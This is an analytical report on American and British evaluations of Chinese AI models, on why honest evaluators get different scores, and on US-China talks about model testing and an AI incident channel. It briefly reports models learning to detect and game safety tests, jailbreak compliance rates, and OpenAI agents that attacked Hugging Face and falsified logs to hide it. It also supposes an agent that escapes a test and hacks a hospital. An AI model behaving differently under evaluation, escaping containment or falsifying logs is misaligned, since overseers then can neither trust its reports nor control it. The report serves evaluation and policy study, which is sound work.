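CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American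 models.

Scores can stop being comparable even within one institute. In December, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. But CAISI had added questions since it tested DeepSeek, and it warned readers not to compare the new figures directly with the old ones.

The most disputed result came in May 2026. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. These are six of the nine scores, in per cent:

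| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |

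V4 kept up in mathematics but did much worse on the two private tests. That could mean its training data included public test questions. It could also mean V4 is weaker at the skills the private tests measure, since it did badly on the public hacking test too.

To combine the scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is:

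p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds of solving any given task. V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of a newsletter on AI models, trace the large gap to three of the nine benchmarks. CAISI ran V4 on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the rest, built PortBench itself, and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. They also object that CAISI used simple agent software instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use. Using Epoch AI's index, they put the gap at three to seven months since early 2025, though Lambert thinks the true gap is larger than Brand does.

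CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not pick them based on V4's failures. But a set with more mathematics and less hacking would have shown a smaller gap.

No detailed Chinese reply to these evaluations seems to be public. Beijing would have reason to doubt them, since Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first one as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's unfavourable findings are easier to believe because it has also published results that favour Chinese models. It found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the public attacks it tried could hijack an agent based on GLM-5.2.

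### The British tests

UK AISI's July 2026 study of how well Chinese open models can hack is a useful check on CAISI's results because it used different tasks. The evaluators gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. They also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

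On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI had already found the two models comparable at hacking. The comparison is better supported because two institutes reached it with different tests. However, the institutes are close allies and CAISI uses British testing software, so their agreement would probably reassure Britain more than China.

UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not look for the prompts and tools that would suit them best. The simulated network had no defenders, so it was easier to attack than a real one. When a model got stuck, the evaluators could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had trouble following a long plan.

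Later that month the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than usual. Western institutes could face similar limits with any Chinese model that stays closed.

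### What outside testing misses

Western institutes can download a Chinese model only after its release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, by which time anyone could have copied them. If a Chinese developer built a more dangerous model and kept it private, foreign institutes might not know it existed.

Tests of downloaded weights also do not cover the safeguards in the developer's hosted service, such as filters on questions and answers. CAISI did not test Z.ai's hosted service, and warned that results there might differ, especially on safeguards. It found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. But it tested the American models with their public filters and GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone running their own copy would use it. Z.ai could fairly object if an American official presented this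 as a finding about its chatbot.

Developers' own results could fill some of these gaps, but Chinese developers publish few that a foreign institute could check. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released by mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those had one by launch. The companies may have tested others privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers.

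### Why honest evaluators disagree

Small choices in testing can change a model's score. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics problems when CAISI left out a short prompt that Z.ai recommends. The prompt is only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence.

A provider may also affect a model's results by compressing it to save memory, limiting the length of its inputs or setting it up incorrectly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to compare their first results with published ones and investigate any large difference. CAISI did this for both V4 and GLM-5.2 by reproducing some of the developers' scores.

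CAISI's own assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but its joint report on Kimi K3 gave the model 24%. The institutes did not explain the difference, which may come from a change in settings. A similar gap between CAISI and a Chinese institute could easily cause a dispute.

Models are also getting better at recognising tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness a few months earlier and were now close to American ones. The same model may behave well in one institute's scenario and badly in another's if the first looks more artificial.

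### Two scores for one model

Suppose a Chinese and an American institute run the same 200 tasks on the same open-weight model. The Chinese institute reports that the model solved 60 tasks (30%), while the American institute reports 84 (42%).

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies by chance, and for a score p on n tasks it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between the two scores, it is:

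√(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.42 × 0.58/200) ≈ 0.048

The scores differ by 0.12, or about 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one in 80 comparisons. The standard error formula treats the two runs as independent, but both institutes used the same tasks, and a model tends to fail the same ones each time. The true standard error is therefore probably smaller, which makes chance an even less likely explanation.

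But the gap could arise without anyone cheating. Suppose the model always solves 12 of the 200 tasks, solves another 96 half the time, and never solves the remaining 92. If the Chinese institute allows one attempt per task, it can expect 12 + 48 = 60 successes, or 30%. If the American institute allows two attempts and counts a task as solved when either succeeds, it can expect 12 + 72 = 84, or 42%. Both reports would be accurate. A better prompt, a larger budget or a more reliable tool could also raise the score.

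The higher score is easier to defend. The American institute can show how the model solved the extra tasks, and the Chinese institute can check those solutions. The Chinese institute cannot prove that 30% is the model's limit, only that its own attempts to get a higher score failed. A rival can therefore check a claim that a model is dangerous more easily than a claim that it is safe, though the proof may reveal a sensitive elicitation method.

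### Ways to settle a disagreement

The institutes could agree in advance on the exact model weights, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules. If they then got 31% and 33%, a difference well within chance, they would know that differences in their methods had caused most of the original gap.

But a fixed protocol may not bring out the model's full ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring answers the same way but allows more freedom in prompting, because a prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another. Each institute could report one score under the common rules, which would be easy to compare, and another from its own best effort, which would better indicate the danger.

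Published logs would help the institutes find the cause of a gap between their results. The Network's members already agree that reports should let others repeat an evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute. Suppose the logs in the example show that 52 tasks were solved in both runs, 8 only in the Chinese run, and 32 only in the American run. If most of those 32 required a tool that kept crashing in the Chinese run, the crashes would explain most of the gap.

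Logs are less useful against deliberate deception. An institute could run a test ten times and publish only the result it liked, although registering the plan beforehand would make this harder. A rival could not expose a forged log by repeating the test once and comparing the wording, because a model's answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The rival would need many runs to show that the claimed success rate was implausible. Logs of weapons tests would be too dangerous to publish.

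A third country could repeat a disputed test. Singapore is a natural candidate because it builds testing software and has worked with both Chinese and Western evaluators, though Beijing might object that Singapore belongs to the Network. In the example, a result of 41% from Singapore would support the American institute's score. A result of 36% would be six points from either score, only about 1.3 standard errors, and would do very little to settle the dispute. With 1,000 tasks, the same six-point difference would be nearly three standard errors, but good tasks are scarce. UK AISI's full set of short hacking tasks has only 96.

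Repeat tests also take time, and a careful check might arrive after attention had moved to newer models. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth place in one ranking of models between July and mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). For a closed American model, the third country would also need the developer's consent and perhaps Washington's, as Britain found in 2026.

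Keeping test questions private addresses the suspicion that a developer has trained its model on them. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Outsiders cannot judge whether such a test is fair, however. An institute could fill it with tasks that happen to suit its own country's models, so a Chinese developer would have to trust CAISI, whereas with a public test CAISI has to trust the developer.

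For an open-weight model, the institutes could avoid this problem by each writing half of the questions after the model's release and then exchanging them. The developer could no longer train the institutes' copies, and both institutes could inspect the whole test. This would work less well for a closed model, because the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers. A Chinese institute checking an American company's model would have to show that company its hidden questions.

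## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on testing and incidents

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, but neither government seems to have published an agreement to do so. These talks take place outside the Network, so they don't allow Chinese evaluators to join its joint tests.

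### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their affirmation did not cover AI testing.

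The talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mainly blames the use of generalist diplomats and security officials to run the channel, without institutions that had both technical skill and authority over AI models. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, describe the American team as technical experts, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies took part in supporting roles.

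A former American official gave a simpler explanation in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). He had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it." His account is more direct evidence, though an agency with a stake in the talks might have pushed harder to continue them.

The same article reports that Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, alarmed both governments and led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, Bessent said that the two countries would establish an AI safety protocol and could talk because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments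 (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Some weeks later, Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no matching statement.

### The September texts

The two sides met in New York on 20 September, during wider trade talks. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles trade with the United States, chaired the AI session, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", a standard diplomatic phrase that reveals little about their content.

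Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, had expected the negotiators to start by defining basic terms, such as "frontier model" (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). If they agreed on a definition, neither government included it in the short passages on AI they published after Xi's visit to Washington later that week.

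The American passage comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes that document, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the passage alongside the Chinese government's version.

| | White House | Chinese government |
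|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a channel | The same |
| Testing models | No commitment | No commitment |

The obvious difference between the two governments' accounts is what they call AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI". The disagreement could matter if the two sides draft rules for the channel. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a duty to report "SI incidents" could seem to exclude an ordinary AI agent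 hacking into a hospital's computers.

### What Bessent said about testing

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Russian state news agency Sputnik carries the same quotation in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

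"Best practices" suggests that each side would describe how it tests, which is far less than giving access to unreleased models or their test results. Even this limited exchange could be difficult, because the two governments mean different things by testing before release. China's compulsory tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, while the main new American process is about hacking.

Trump created that process by executive order on 2 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the American lead in AI. According to Asia Society, national security agencies work with CAISI to develop a benchmark for deciding when a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days'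 access to such a model before release, but they can decline.

The benchmark is classified because its threshold could reveal something about American cyber operations. American officials could therefore tell their Chinese counterparts how they organise a review, but probably not what they test or which score they would find worrying.

There is also little sign that Beijing gives testing the same priority. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian written after a conversation with someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, set out three directions for the November talks: how to grade AI risks, what incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring more countries into the discussion. Testing before release was not on the list, although negotiators who try to define a serious loss of control will soon need a test for it.

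Some Chinese experts do want to discuss testing. In May, a scholar at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises on AI emergencies, according to AI Safety in China. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese business publication Caixin, argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Abiri's proposal concerns duties for companies, so it goes well beyond Bessent's.

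### Shenzhen and the session planned for 27 November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. If this meant common limits on models, it would be the most important result of the talks so far.

The claim about "minimum guardrails" has weak support. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on Bessent's account of the meeting, describes an understanding about military decisions but does not mention minimum guardrails. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. No White House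 text appears to confirm the phrase, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. The phrase may be somebody's summary of a general conversation, and it is not good evidence of an agreement on testing.

Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

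United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next session of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Officials were still working out the agenda and the participants, both online and in person. Abiri's article of 24 November described the session as upcoming. It is unclear whether the session took place or who attended, so it is too early to say that the exchange on testing has begun.

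The September wording is ambiguous. According to the Korea Times, the "next exchange" appeared to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, both governments could claim to have kept their promise even if no American and Chinese evaluators had met.

### How an incident alert would work

The incident channel is the firmer commitment, because both governments put it in writing. Suppose an AI agent built by a Chinese company escapes from a test and shuts down an American hospital's computers. A useful alert would require roughly four steps:

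1. The company discovers what happened and reports it to the Chinese government.
2. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to tell the United States.
3. A known contact in Beijing informs a known contact in Washington.
4. Technical staff in both countries work out what the agent did, whether it is still active and whether anyone directed it.

Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States would have trouble creating one because CAISI's agreements with developers and the June order both rely on voluntary cooperation. Even a legal duty to report would not be enough if the company had not noticed the incident. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

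Experts disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. An agent that copied a ministry's files without damaging anything would probably count for Triolo but might not for Chan. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, includes deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents during research.

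A low threshold would give evaluators more near misses to learn from, but each alert would also reveal a weakness to a rival, so governments would be tempted to report late or leave out the useful details. Yuyuan Tantian therefore wants the rules to specify deadlines, the information to be shared and the consequences for a government that fails to report. The September texts include none of these provisions.

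The contact point is also unsettled. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks who would staff each end of the line. Sisson thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. For most other incidents, officials would need people who could read an agent's logs, and Triolo suggests these people could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

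Evaluators could contribute most at this stage by running the same model in a simulated network to see whether it attacked again without instructions. A second attack would not prove that nobody had ordered the first, but it would make an accident more plausible. American evaluators could run this test on an open-weight Chinese model without help, but Chinese evaluators would need American help to test a closed American model.

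It is unclear whether any part of the channel works yet. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say in his November speech whether the channel was operational.

### Who could speak for each government

Asia Society argues that neither country has a single body with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. Its analysis predates the September talks, but the divisions it describes are still a useful guide to who would need to be involved.

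| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department and its nuclear security agency for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and other technical institutions |
| Security | National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Office of the National Cyber Director | Ministries of public security and state security, the armed forces |
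| Technology and industry | Commerce Department, White House science office | Planning commission (NDRC), industry ministry, science ministry |
| Clearing models for release | No agency has general authority | Cyberspace Administration of China, for public services |
| Talks with the other side | Treasury, State Department | Vice Premier He, foreign ministry, commerce ministry |

China's internet regulator has more power over an AI release than any American agency, but Asia Society does not consider it a specialist in frontier risks. CAISI has the most testing expertise in the American government but cannot stop a release. The Treasury leads the American side of the talks with a small staff and has little experience with AI.

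CAISI's position within the US government is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while the government carried out the executive order, although it later published findings on Kimi K3 jointly with the British institute. A Chinese official might reasonably ask whether a commitment from CAISI would outlast its current leadership.

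Neither CAISI nor CnAISDA has a known role in the dialogue. They do not appear in either government's September passages or in the reports of Bessent's speech. Asia Society thinks any agreement will need a way to incorporate advice from both, but the two are a poor match. CnAISDA does no testing itself, and CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models make it an awkward diplomatic partner.

Asia Society hopes the talks will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give that group more power. This could do more for Chinese testing than the exchange itself. An early sign would be technical people in the Chinese delegation, such as Zeng Yi, whom Asia Society says to watch for.

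Asia Society suggests starting with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because neither government wants terrorists to obtain such weapons, while hacking is more sensitive after Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure and the accusations of copying. Without exchanging the test questions, the two governments could compare who conducts such tests, when a developer must allow them and what happens after a bad result.

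### Trump's objections and the chip controls

In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI but also said "we have to watch it." His position does not rule out talks between the two governments about testing methods. It is a bigger obstacle to the incident channel, because a law requiring American companies to report incidents would be regulation even if it served an agreement with only one other country. Washington may have to rely on what its companies report voluntarily.

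The talks have continued despite the chip controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The leaders still met, and Abiri still expected the AI session eight days after the new restrictions.

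But the controls could add to Chinese fears of containment and so make an exchange on testing less frank. After the summit, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Tighter limits on rented chips could also leave Chinese developers with less computing power for tests, which some people in the Chinese industry say is already scarce.

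Bessent and Chan both link Washington's willingness to talk to its confidence that it is ahead. That confidence could fade if Chinese models catch up, though a closer race would also make accidents more worrying for both sides. Trade is a more immediate risk to the talks, because officials have prepared the AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations, and the two countries' tariff truce expires in January 2027. Trump and Xi are expected to discuss the truce when they meet in Miami in mid-December, and a breakdown there could also halt the AI talks.
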